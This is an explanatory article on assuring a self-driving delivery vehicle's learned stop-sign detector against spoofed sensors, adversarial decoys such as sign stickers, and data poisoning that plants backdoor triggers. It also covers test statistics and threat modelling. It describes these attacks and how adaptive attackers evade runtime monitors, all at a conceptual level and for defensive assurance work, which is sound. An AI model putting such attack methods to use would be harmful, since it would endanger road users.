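# Continuous assurance of machine-learning components against spoofed sensors, decoys and biased training data

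## Assurance and the three routes of manipulation

Continuous assurance is the practice of keeping the case for a system's safety or security valid after the system goes into use. Engineers monitor the assumptions behind the case and revise it when one of them fails. This matters most for systems with machine-learning components, such as the object detector in a self-driving car, whose behaviour is learned from data instead of written as rules by a programmer. An authority that approves such a system relies heavily on tests, which cover only the inputs that somebody thought of or happened to record. An attacker can look for inputs the tests missed. The attacker can feed a sensor false signals (spoofing), place deceptive objects in the scene (decoys) or tamper with the data from which the component learns (data poisoning).

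### A learned component between sensor and brake

Training starts from a set of example inputs, each paired with the right answer. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, write the pairs as (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ) and assume that some unknown function f produced every answer. Training adjusts the parameters of another function, h, until it approximates f, by reducing the loss, a number that measures how far h is from the right answers. For a road-sign detector, x is a camera image, and a single high-definition frame holds over six million values. Their detector first draws a box around each object in the frame, then assigns a label such as "car" or "stop sign" to the contents of each box.

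In the pipeline that Paterson and colleagues describe, the detector's output goes to a database that tracks objects and estimates where they are heading. A decision component reads the database and chooses an action, which the brakes, accelerator and steering carry out. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2021) presents the same arrangement as a loop of monitoring, analysis, planning and execution. Machine-learning components can do the analysis, the planning or both, and every action changes the surroundings that the sensors measure next.

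An error in perception therefore carries through to the vehicle's behaviour. A missed stop sign can send a vehicle into a junction at speed even though its braking software has no fault. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* that a vehicle calculates its behaviour from a model of the world built by learned perception, and that on the traditional view of dependable engineering nobody can assure that model's accuracy. Paterson and colleagues are more hopeful, and offer a six-stage method for building a safety case around this kind of detector.

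Both camps start from the same difficulty. In conventional software, engineers break a broad requirement into precise ones and trace each to the design and the code, so a reviewer can find out what any line is for. A trained detector has no line of code for stop signs, only numerical parameters that act together. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), says that a large share of the requirements is in the training data, which express them imprecisely, for example through pictures of what counts as a stop sign. Faults are also harder to repair, because a failed test gives little indication of what to change. Nor can engineers check every input, because an open road can produce far more than anyone could list. Hawkins and Shahbeigi's *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components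 in Autonomous Systems* (2025) therefore warns that the traditional ways of writing safety requirements may not suit such components well.

### Claim, argument and evidence

Engineers set out the grounds for trusting a system in an assurance case. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) summarises the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, under which an assurance case includes one or more top-level claims, a supporting argument, evidence and explicit assumptions. For a delivery vehicle, a claim might be that version 14 of its detector finds stop signs reliably enough for daytime deliveries in a particular town. Test results and labelling records would be evidence. The argument explains how the evidence supports the claim, usually by splitting the claim into smaller ones that individual pieces of evidence can support directly. The case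 becomes a certification argument when the developer submits it to an authority that decides whether the vehicle may operate.

The version number and the town in that claim matter because, without such limits, nobody could tell when the claim had expired. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that a top-level claim name the model version, the operating domain and the criteria for acceptable risk, among other things.

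Assurance gives justified confidence rather than a guarantee, which Dstl calls "ensurance". Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) explain in *Assurance 2.0* that the premises and conclusions of an assurance case are plausible rather than certain. A reviewer can demand that developers search for doubts and make a conscious decision about each one they find. A recorded doubt is called a defeater. It may show that the evidence is too weak for the claim, or introduce other evidence that contradicts the claim. Dstl's rule of thumb is that developers who have found no negative evidence have probably not looked hard enough.

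Bloomfield and Rushby also offer a way to judge how much a piece of evidence is worth. Let c be the claim and e the evidence. P(e | c) is then the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | not c) the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. One measure, from Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)).

A value near 1 marks strong evidence, a value near 0 marks evidence that would have appeared whether or not the claim was true, and a negative value counts against the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby do not recommend using real numbers in most cases, since rough judgements of "low" or "high" are enough. Their example is a test oracle, which testers use to decide whether an outcome is correct. Developers had validated the oracle thoroughly against the previous version of the system, but the requirements had since changed slightly.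 The measure is zero for the changed requirements, so the validation provides no support there without further evidence.

Developers often retrain learned components, so evidence commonly describes an older version. The components' surroundings change too. Kelly (2026) argues in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* that confidence in a safety argument has to follow these changes, because an argument stays valid only while its evidence does. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* describes how, in practice, operators monitor whether the system is still within the limits that its evidence supports, and step in or revalidate it when it is not.

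### The delivery vehicle and the ways into it

An imaginary automated delivery vehicle, built on the pipeline above, carries a camera, a LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses) and a satellite-navigation receiver. Camera and LiDAR data go to a learned object detector, and the detector's output goes through the object database to the decision component. The position from the satellite receiver goes straight to route planning. Each month the operator collects recordings from the whole fleet, people label them, and a training run produces a new detector. Engineers test it and send it to every vehicle.

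In spoofing, an attacker feeds false signals to a sensor, either by sending the LiDAR light pulses that it registers as reflections or by transmitting imitation satellite signals to the receiver. In the notation used earlier, x no longer describes the street. The detector may then process a false measurement correctly and still put a non-existent obstacle in the database. False satellite signals do not reach the detector, so improving the detector cannot protect against them.

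A decoy is placed in the scene itself. The sensors work as designed and x accurately records what is there, but the attacker has chosen a scene for which h(x) differs from f(x). Much of the research concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often only slightly, so that the model errs where a person would not. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST, cites an experiment in which researchers misled a sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on road signs. A physical pattern has to work at different distances and angles, in different lighting and through an imperfect camera. Object detectors are harder to fool than plain classifiers because the attacker has to succeed in many boxes at different scales.

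Data poisoning happens weeks earlier, while the operator is collecting or labelling the month's recordings. By the time the vehicle is on the road, its sensors may be sound and the street ordinary, but the poisoning has changed h. The attacker may want the detector to make errors on a few particular inputs or to perform worse overall. A backdoor is a learned response that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose, and Dstl warns that altering a small amount of data is enough to create one. The detector behaves normally without the trigger, which makes the backdoor both useful to the attacker and hard to spot.

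These routes can overlap. A backdoor attack needs access to the training data and later a trigger in front of the camera. Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy lists no other attack class in the literature as requiring control at both times. Monthly retraining also gives people in the street some influence over the training set. A strange object left on a pavement acts as a decoy, and it may become a training example the next month if passing vehicles record it. Whoever left it there does not control its label, but that does not fully protect the training set, because the taxonomy includes "clean-label" poisoning, which works without control over labels.

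### What the attacker knows, and how probing works

Researchers sort attacks by how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the learned component, including its training data, architecture and training settings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the component's interior and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters. For the delivery vehicle, these attackers might be, in that order, an employee with access to the development servers, a stranger who watches whether the vehicle brakes, and a former supplier.

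Few attackers have white-box knowledge, but Vassilev and colleagues explain that it is still worth studying because it exposes a system to the worst case. Keeping the model secret offers limited protection, because an attacker can try an input, observe the result, adjust the input towards the desired error and try again. This search is easier when the system returns a confidence score, but it also works when only the final label is visible. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

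That figure is more realistic for attacking a model behind an online interface than a van on a public road, where nobody can hold up several hundred altered signs without drawing attention. But an attacker can train a substitute model, use full knowledge of it to develop an attack, and then try that attack on the real target. Such attacks often transfer, apparently because different models learn overlapping decision boundaries.

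Real attackers may not use such sophisticated methods. Vassilev and colleagues report a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, whose creators had used simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring rather than mathematical optimisation. A study of one product in another field cannot establish what attackers of vehicles will do, but it is a reason not to assume that only sophisticated attacks are dangerous.

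An attacker's knowledge of the defence is separate from their knowledge of the model. An adaptive attacker knows which protections are in place and designs the attack around them. For example, an operator might install a runtime monitor, a separate check that raises an alarm whenever camera and LiDAR disagree. An attacker who is unaware of the monitor may fool only the camera and trip the alarm, whereas an adaptive attacker looks for a way to make both sensors agree on the same false reading. According to Vassilev and colleagues, machine-learning researchers have repeatedly published defences that looked good against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones. A test against an attacker who did not know of the defence therefore shows only how the defence performs against that attacker.

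### Failure, change and attack

A vehicle might drive past a stop sign without stopping because its camera is faulty, the town has introduced a new sign design, snow has covered half of the sign, or somebody has stuck a pattern on it. The symptom is the same in each case, and the logs may look similar.

Dstl separates some of these cases by kind of input. The operational domain covers all the inputs the algorithm should expect in use. It includes a failure domain, for inputs received when a neighbouring part breaks, and an adversarial domain, for inputs received during a deliberate attack. Natural change, by contrast, shifts the operational domain itself, so test data that represented the streets well in spring may no longer do so in January.

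For assurance, the difference that matters is that an attacker responds to countermeasures, while natural causes of failure do not. Mud on a lens does not adapt when the operator fits a wiper, and a new sign design stays learnable. In his 2001 foreword to Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, Bruce Schneier contrasts "Murphy's computer", which has to work despite random errors, with "Satan's computer", which has to work while an intelligent opponent tries to make it fail in the worst way at the worst time. Anderson and Roger Needham had coined the second phrase.

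Safety here means the absence of unacceptable harm, whatever the cause, and security means resistance to people who intend a failure. The two overlap wherever an attack on the vehicle could injure someone, but they sometimes conflict. A cautious vehicle stops when in doubt, which is usually safe but helps an attacker who wants to block deliveries. Dstl notes that opponents could easily game a purely "benevolent" design to keep it from doing its job. A safety engineer may accept an error that occurs once in a very large number of encounters, but rarity offers little protection against an attacker who has found the conditions for the error and can set them up again.

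The measure of evidence in *Assurance 2.0* shows how much the weight of a test result depends on the claim it supports. Suppose, with made-up probabilities, that a detector is tested on ordinary street recordings. For the claim "the detector reads stop signs on ordinary streets", a good detector might pass with probability 0.95 and a bad one with probability 0.05, which gives a measure of 0.9. For the claim "nobody can make the detector misread a stop sign", a resistant detector might pass the same test with probability 0.95 and a vulnerable one with probability 0.90, so the measure falls to about 0.03. The questions for an assurance case are therefore which evidence would have come out differently if an adversary could succeed, and whether that evidence would still separate resistant detectors from vulnerable ones once the adversary knew about it.

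## What a passed test shows, and what it does not

Suppose engineers run version 14 of the delivery vehicle's detector on 10,000 recorded encounters with stop signs, and it reads every sign correctly. They can rule out a high failure rate, because a detector that failed often would probably have failed at least once in 10,000 attempts, but they cannot conclude that it never fails. How low a rate they can claim depends on the number of tests and on assumptions that hold fairly well for weather and traffic but poorly for an attacker.

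### From a clean record to a failure rate

Let p be the probability that the detector fails in one encounter, where encounters follow the operational profile, the distribution of inputs that the system will meet in use. If p stays constant and the tests are independent, the probability of passing all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from the same binomial model. To get a bound at 95% confidence, engineers find the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

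(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. With n = 10,000 the bound is 0.0003, or three misread signs in 10,000 encounters.

The 95% means that software worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every test, as Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. People often misread it as a 95% probability that this particular detector meets the bound. To state that probability, an assessor also needs a view of how likely various failure rates were before testing began.

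The derivation assumes that the tests represent actual use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that when people speak loosely of a program's reliability, they mean its reliability in a particular environment, and that nobody could yet predict reliability in one environment from tests in another. If a component is tested on ten thousand recordings from dry summer streets, the 3/n bound therefore does not apply to its use in January.

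The tests must also be independent, which consecutive video frames are not. If glare hides a sign in one frame, it will probably hide it in the next. Salako and Zhao use a model in which λ is the probability that another failure directly follows a failure. A hypothetical detector that fails on one frame in 1,000, more than three times the bound above, would pass 10,000 independent tests with a probability of about 0.00005. If λ is 0.99, failures come in runs of about 100 frames. The same detector would then pass 10,000 consecutive frames with a probability of about 0.90, so a pass would give the engineers very little evidence despite the large number of tests.

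Finally, the system must stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make software, and that apparently the only way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the software for a long time without seeing a failure caused by it. If the system is retrained monthly, the 10,000 passes are, strictly speaking, evidence only about version 14, and version 15 starts again at zero.

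### The limits on testing for very low rates

A bound of three in 10,000 is far too weak for a vehicle that passes many stop signs a day. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company can tolerate at most 10⁻⁸ such accidents per mile. By the 3/n rule, it would have to drive 300 million miles without one to show that it meets this limit. A fleet of 100 vans, each covering 2,000 miles a month, would take 125 years to drive that far.

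Butler and Finelli described this problem earlier for aviation, with more extreme numbers. They took a requirement of at most a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour mission, which implies a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. The expected wait for the first failure is 114 years if 10,000 copies run at once. Budgets for such expensive systems usually allow about ten copies at most, which raises the expected wait to more than 114,000 years. An estimate based on one observed failure would still have large statistical errors.

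Finding and fixing faults does not remove this limit. Littlewood and Strigini tracked a command and control system through its testing. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total test time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause failures most often show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less.

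For an assessor with no prior beliefs, a system that has run for t₀ hours without a failure has a probability of t₀/(t + t₀) of surviving another t hours. A thousand failure-free hours therefore give an even chance of another thousand. Anyone who wants an even chance of 10⁹ failure-free hours must first observe 10⁹ such hours, or start with very strong prior beliefs and be able to defend them. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing, with the caveat that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

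### Combining tests with partial beliefs

Bayesian inference can add other evidence to the test record, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. Few assessors can justify one, and when the data contain few or no failures, the choice of prior can determine the result. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial prior. In Zhao, Salako and colleagues' *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), the assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is at or below an engineering goal g, and a floor below which no vehicle's rate could plausibly fall. Infinitely many priors fit those statements, and the method finds the one that gives the claim the least support.

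For a clean record and a claimed bound b above g, the worst prior puts all the favourable belief at g and all the rest just above b. The assessor's confidence that the failure rate is at most b is then at least

θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

If g = 0.00001, b = 0.0003 and n = 10,000, an assessor who starts with θ = 0.5 ends up about 95% confident, while one who starts with θ = 0.1 ends up about 67% confident after the same tests. The result therefore depends heavily on the argument for θ. Zhao and colleagues would base that argument on sources such as simulation, the record of similar systems, and verification of a simple safety subsystem that can stop the vehicle without relying on machine learning.

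An assessment can be conservative about one input and still be too optimistic overall. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that without enough initial confidence, further failure-free testing eventually lowers confidence in the system. This happens because an extremely long clean record is unlikely even for good software if the tests are independent, but remains likely for bad software whose failures come in clusters. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that even assessors who try to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions when logs count failures without recording whether each was a false alarm or a missed hazard.

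This line of work makes monthly retraining somewhat easier to assure. Salako and Muhammad cite methods that carry confidence over from an old version to a new one, provided the assessor can argue that the change was an improvement. They also cite methods that release a vehicle in stages, so that early operation supports later, wider use. But an attacker who poisoned the delivery vehicle's recordings for the month would undermine the assumption that retraining had improved it.

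### What changes when somebody chooses the inputs

An attacker can break all three assumptions. The attacker picks encounters for their chance of causing a failure, so they no longer come from the operational profile that the engineers sampled. Attempts are no longer independent, because each can build on the last. The attacker can also help change the system through its training data, or change the attack after the operator changes the system.

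The risk that ordinary tests estimate is an average. With h for the detector and f for the right answer, as before, it is

R_average = P[h(x) ≠ f(x)],

where x comes from the operational profile. Let A(x) be the set of inputs into which an attacker can turn x, including x itself. The worst-case risk is

R_worst = P[h(x′) ≠ f(x′) for at least one x′ in A(x)].

Adversarial risk is the error rate when an attacker can replace each input x with any input in a set A(x), which includes x itself. It can never be lower than the average error rate on unaltered inputs. Researchers usually let A(x) contain every input within a distance ε of x, and *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) notes that the two risks are equal when ε is zero. For a stop sign on a street, A(x) would be the images of that junction with any pattern somebody could print and stick on the sign. That set is hard to write down,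 and a random test covers almost none of it.

If the detector fails on one combination of sign, angle and sticker that occurs once in a million encounters in ordinary traffic, ten thousand random tests will miss it with probability (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. A 95% chance of finding it would take three million tests. A guided search may find it much sooner. Whoever finds the combination can then set it up at a junction of their choice, and it will work on every van in the fleet because they all run the same version.

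A network can make no errors on a large random test and still make errors that a deliberate search can find. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) observed this on an artificial task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. They trained a network to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions a point lay on. The network made no errors on 20 million random points from the spheres, but a search that followed its gradients found points on the same spheres that it misclassified.

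Uesato and colleagues compared random testing with a guided search for failures in simulation. They trained a predictor on the failures of earlier, weaker versions of an agent, drew many starting conditions from the ordinary distribution, and ran the finished agent only on those the predictor rated most dangerous. For a simulated humanoid, random testing needed a median of 110,000 episodes to find one fall, and the guided search needed 33. In a driving simulator, the medians were 1,000 and 5. An outsider would not have the developer's training records, so these figures overstate how quickly an attacker with little access could find a failure. They also show that passing a random test was a poor reason for the developer to stop looking for failures.

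### When adversarial inputs must exist

Better training may not eliminate these failures. Several theorists have asked whether any classifier could be free of adversarial examples, and the answer depends on how the data are distributed in the space of possible inputs.

For the two spheres, Gilmer and colleagues proved a limit that holds whatever the model's architecture. If a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere (radius 1), the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most roughly Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In 500 dimensions, the limit is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1%. Cutting the error rate to one in ten million raises it to only about 0.23. Errors that are very rare in tests can therefore lie close to almost every input. The limit does not apply to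 a model with no errors, and one of their simpler networks reached that state with unlimited training data.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, dropped the need for any initial error. They considered images as points in a cube, with every pixel value between 0 and 1, and assumed that no class is packed too densely into one part of it. Let U be the highest density that a class reaches. In the form that Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) give in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, which corrects a misprint, the probability that a random image of the class is either misclassified or within ε of an adversarial example is at least

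1 − U e^(−πε²)/(2πε),

provided the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to that class. If a class filled the cube evenly, U would be 1, and at ε = 1 the bound would already exceed 99%. That is a tiny step in a cube with thousands of dimensions.

Real images are spread unevenly through the cube. Nearly all of it is visual noise, and pictures of stop signs take up a tiny part. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal and colleagues, 2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if much of the data's probability lies in sets of small volume. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues checked three image collections and found that classes do occupy such small volumes, increasingly so at higher resolution. They estimated the volumes from tens of thousands of altered copies of each class's images, so the figures are rough. With these estimates, the bound above falls below zero and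 guarantees nothing. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) similarly suggests that the geometry of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, would alone allow a classifier with an adversarial risk as low as 6.3% at a perturbation size common in the field, although nobody may be able to train such a classifier.

So the theorems do not prove that a secure stop-sign detector is impossible, nor do they show that existing ones are secure. When Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked 192 trained networks, including many with defences, attacks generally became easier as resolution rose. For one undefended network on pictures of vegetable seeds, the distortion needed to fool it on 90% of images fell by a factor of ten between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels. Their attacker had full access to the network and could alter each pixel, which a person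 with stickers cannot do. An approving authority still has to find out empirically whether a particular detector resists particular attackers. Certified bounds can settle parts of that question, for precisely defined sets of changes to the input.

### Putting attacks into the failure rate

A certification argument usually needs a figure for the risk in actual use, where most encounters are innocent. Let a be the share of encounters in which somebody attacks, and s the attack success rate. The overall risk is

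r = (1 − a)p + as.

Suppose the risk of failure from natural causes, p, is one in a million per encounter, one encounter in 10,000 is an attack, and half of attacks succeed. The overall risk, r, is then about 0.000051, or 51 times p. Attacks account for 98% of the failures, so halving p reduces the overall risk by only about 1%. At the same success rate, attacks add as much risk as all natural causes once they make up two encounters in a million.

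Ordinary tests measure neither a nor s. Recordings from a month without attacks cannot show how an attack would turn out, however many there are. Even if the recordings included a few attacks, engineers would need labels to tell them from natural failures, and the measured success rate would apply only to that month's attackers. Engineers can estimate s by attacking the detector themselves, but the result holds only for the attacks they tried. The share a depends on what people decide to do, so it can stay at zero for years and then jump within a week after somebody posts a video of an attack.

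The share of attacks, a, and their success rate, s, are also unlikely to be independent. People repeat and copy a trick that works, and may abandon one that usually fails. For example, let a = 0.0002 × s, which gives the same one in 10,000 when s is 0.5. If a defence cuts s to 0.05, a falls too, and the overall risk drops to about 1.5 times p. With a fixed at one in 10,000, the risk would drop only to about 6 times p. An attack that always succeeded would raise it to about 201 times p. The relation could also reverse if a determined attacker needs only one success and responds to a stronger defence by trying more often. An assessor therefore cannot estimate a from a quiet period and multiply it by the success rate of a newly discovered attack.

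### Is the environment an adversary?

David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research organisation that advises the US government, writes in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems* (2019) that for establishing dependability "the environment might as well be an adversary". He argues that a complex environment can deny a system information or mislead it just as an opponent can, and that nobody can test against every possibility in either case.

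His remedy is evidence-based licensure, in which a certifying authority would license a system for defined conditions, much as a driving licence covers cars but not motorcycles. Developers would gather evidence throughout development and operation instead of in separate test phases. They would also examine how the system reached its decisions. If a vehicle hits a tree, testers should be able to tell whether it failed to see the tree, failed to recognise it, did not understand that trees are solid, planned a bad path, or chose the tree to avoid something worse. Confidence in how the system would behave in untested situations would then depend on evidence that it acts for the right reasons. IDA's *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (2016) had already called comprehensive testing impractical or impossible for systems that keep learning. The US Department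 of Defense has since moved in a similar direction. Its *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends aggregating evidence and validating systems continuously.

The obvious reply to Tate is that natural causes, such as the mud on the lens, do not adapt. In Uesato and colleagues' notation, situations that arise from the environment follow a fixed distribution, P(x), while an adversary draws each new situation from a distribution that can depend on every earlier attempt, P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

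The reply goes a little too far for a city street. Seasons shift the distribution, and a snowstorm covers many signs on the same day, which breaks independence even though nobody intends harm. Pedestrians who learn that the van always yields may also start stepping out in front of it, without wanting to make it fail. Tate's advice is therefore sound for finding failures, because a developer who searches like an adversary will also find dangerous situations that weather or traffic could produce.

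A failure rate calculated from test findings is not a reliable guide to attacks. A million uneventful encounters are good evidence about snow, which does not adapt to the component, but weak evidence about an attacker who has not yet tried or is still looking for a way in. Evidence-based licensure has the same problem if the evidence it accumulates comes mostly from normal operation. A licence for the delivery vehicle would have to state which attacks the evidence covers as well as which streets, and it would have to be open to suspension on new evidence about attacks, even if the vehicle's ordinary record stayed clean.

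### What ordinary tests establish

The 10,000 recordings are still useful. Because worst-case risk is never below average risk, a detector that often fails on ordinary streets also fails the security claim, and the developer finds that out without simulating any attacks. Running the same recordings through versions 14 and 15 can expose a regression before the new detector reaches the fleet. If they are a representative, independent sample, the recordings also bound p, which is the larger part of the risk when attacks are rare or weak enough.

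The tests also supply a factor that any attack study needs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model classified the image correctly beforehand, so that

accuracy under attack = ordinary accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

A detector with 99% ordinary accuracy and a 90% attack success rate gets about 10% of attacked images right. The clean recordings are enough to measure ordinary accuracy, but measuring the attack success rate requires attacking the detector. The recordings can support a claim such as "In daytime encounters like those sampled in this town, with nobody interfering, version 14 misreads fewer than three stop signs in 10,000, at 95% confidence."

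## Threat modelling at design time

Engineers have to decide which attacks to try on their detector before they can measure how often those attacks succeed, and they usually decide through threat modelling. They start from a diagram of the system, list the ways somebody could abuse it, and decide what to do about each one. They do this at design time because adding a sensor or changing who labels the data costs much less then than after the system is deployed. A reviewer of the assurance case can later compare the list with the test evidence to see which attacks nobody tried.

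### Drawing the data flows

The diagram shows where data come from, where they go and who can access them on the way. In *AI Security Assurance*, Shukla, Wen and Katt (2025) recommend that it cover inputs, processing, outputs, storage and outside dependencies. They have not yet validated their conceptual framework on real systems, but this part of it is ordinary good practice.

The delivery van has a fast data flow, which runs from the street through its sensors and software to the brakes. It also has a slow one, a monthly loop in which the vans send recordings to the operator's servers and receive a new detector trained on them.

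Engineers then mark who can affect each stage. Passers-by can change what the sensors measure, and the LiDAR's supplier can change its firmware. Labellers, who often work for another company, decide what the detector learns to classify as a stop sign. *Data*, an entry in the D3FEND catalogue kept by the US research organisation MITRE, describes attackers who alter the labels at an outside labelling service.

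Microsoft's STRIDE checklist helps analysts go through the drawing systematically. *CORTEX* (2025) lists STRIDE's six categories as spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Analysts apply them either to each element in the drawing or to each interaction between two elements. At the labelling server, spoofing would be somebody logging in with a labeller's password, and tampering would be somebody changing a label. Repudiation, which is easy to overlook without a checklist, would mean that nobody could later prove who had labelled a frame.

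STRIDE fits the camera less well. Putting a sticker on a stop sign involves no impersonation and does not alter the image between the lens and the detector. An analyst can stretch "tampering" to include changes to the physical scene, but one who works mechanically through the diagram's boxes and arrows may not think to do so. Mauri and Damiani proposed STRIDE-AI, an extension for machine-learning pipelines. It helps analysts identify threats in a structured way but, as *CORTEX* notes, does not score their severity.

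### Describing the attacker

A usable threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget, because a threat such as "somebody fools the camera" is too vague to test. For example, the attacker might be a resident who wants LiDAR-equipped vans off the street, knows only what the LiDAR's maker has published, can stand on the pavement at any hour, and has €2,000 and a month of free evenings. Engineers can design a test around this attacker, and a reviewer can object that the real one would have more money.

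Much of the vocabulary for threat modelling comes from the NIST taxonomy. The current edition dates from March 2025; Vassilev and colleagues posted a corrected file that April and flagged a further error in June. The taxonomy divides attackers' goals into availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. It also lists six capabilities: control of training data, the model, test inputs, source code and labels, and the ability to query the model. Some attackers lack control over labels.

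When engineers apply the taxonomy to a vehicle, they should record both integrity and availability violations. A false obstacle violates the detector's integrity because the detector gives a wrong output, but a van that keeps stopping for false obstacles has an availability problem. The taxonomy also classes both false LiDAR returns and a stickered sign as evasion because both change the inputs to a trained model, although the two attacks require different equipment and different countermeasures. The taxonomy's categories do not include the attacker's time or money.

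MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, sorts attackers' behaviour into tactics, which are intermediate goals, and techniques, which are ways of reaching them. Version 2026.07 has 16 tactics, from reconnaissance to impact. Each technique has a maturity label such as "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized", so engineers can give more weight to methods that attackers have actually used. MITRE D3FEND's *Physical Environment Access* reproduces the ATLAS technique that covers both the LiDAR and sign examples, in which an attacker influences a model through the place where it collects data. MITRE D3FEND's *Poison Training Data* covers changes to data or labels that plant a weakness for later use.

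Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases and added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. They highlight threats to language models and AI agents as an area of growth. The 16 contributing organisations they thank include banks, security firms and a hospital group, but no carmaker. A vehicle team should expect ATLAS to cover stolen passwords and compromised data suppliers better than the effects of lasers on sensors. D3FEND is meant to link attacks to the parts of a system they affect, but it does not yet do so for the three entries above.

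### Attack trees and the rating of feasibility

An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the root and the ways to reach it as branches. Some branches are alternatives, so the attacker needs only one. Others are steps that must all succeed. Suppose the goal is a backdoor in next month's detector. One path has three steps: the attacker stages street scenes for passing vans to record, the scenes receive a label that helps the attack, and the attacker later shows the trigger to a van. In another path, the attacker changes the labels at the labelling company and then shows the trigger to a van.

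Carmakers can rate such paths using ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021). The standard is voluntary, but manufacturers often use it to show that they comply with the UN's vehicle cybersecurity rules. As *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) summarises its method, called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), engineers identify assets and threat scenarios, rate the possible damage, work out attack paths and rate how feasible each path is. They then combine the ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5 and decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk. They rate damage separately for safety, finance, operations and privacy, from negligible to severe.

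The standard does not prescribe how to rate feasibility. One of its example methods adds up scores for elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the component, window of opportunity and equipment, so it covers the attacker's resources, which the NIST categories leave out. Another considers only whether the attacker works over a network, from nearby, locally or by physical contact. It gives more remote attackers a higher rating, according to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023). That makes sense for hackers, who can attack many cars from a desk, but it could badly underrate the threat of someone putting stickers on a sign, which requires physical presence but no access to the van and hardly any money.

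A path has several steps, so engineers also need a rule for combining them. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025), which describes a tool called DefenseWeaver, lets the hardest step set the rating of the whole path. Where several paths lead to the same threat, the standard's example is to take the most feasible one. If f is the feasibility of a step, the two rules together give

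F = max over paths (min over steps f).

In this made-up example, ratings run from 1 (very low) to 4 (high). The three steps of the street path score 4, 2 and 4, and the two steps at the labelling company score 3 and 4. Each path gets its lowest score, so the street path gets 2 and the labelling path gets 3. The threat as a whole gets the higher of the two, which is 3, or medium. A team that forgot the labelling company would have rated the threat low. The formula also treats ten steps of medium difficulty as no harder than one, although a real attacker would find ten harder.

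ISO/SAE define attack feasibility as the ease of carrying out an attack and express risk in terms of feasibility and impact. This does not account for how many people will want to attack, so an easy attack gets a high feasibility rating even if nobody wants to try it. None of these ratings is a probability, so engineers cannot substitute F for either the share of attacks or the attack success rate in the formula for overall risk. The rating is better suited to deciding which attack paths to test first.

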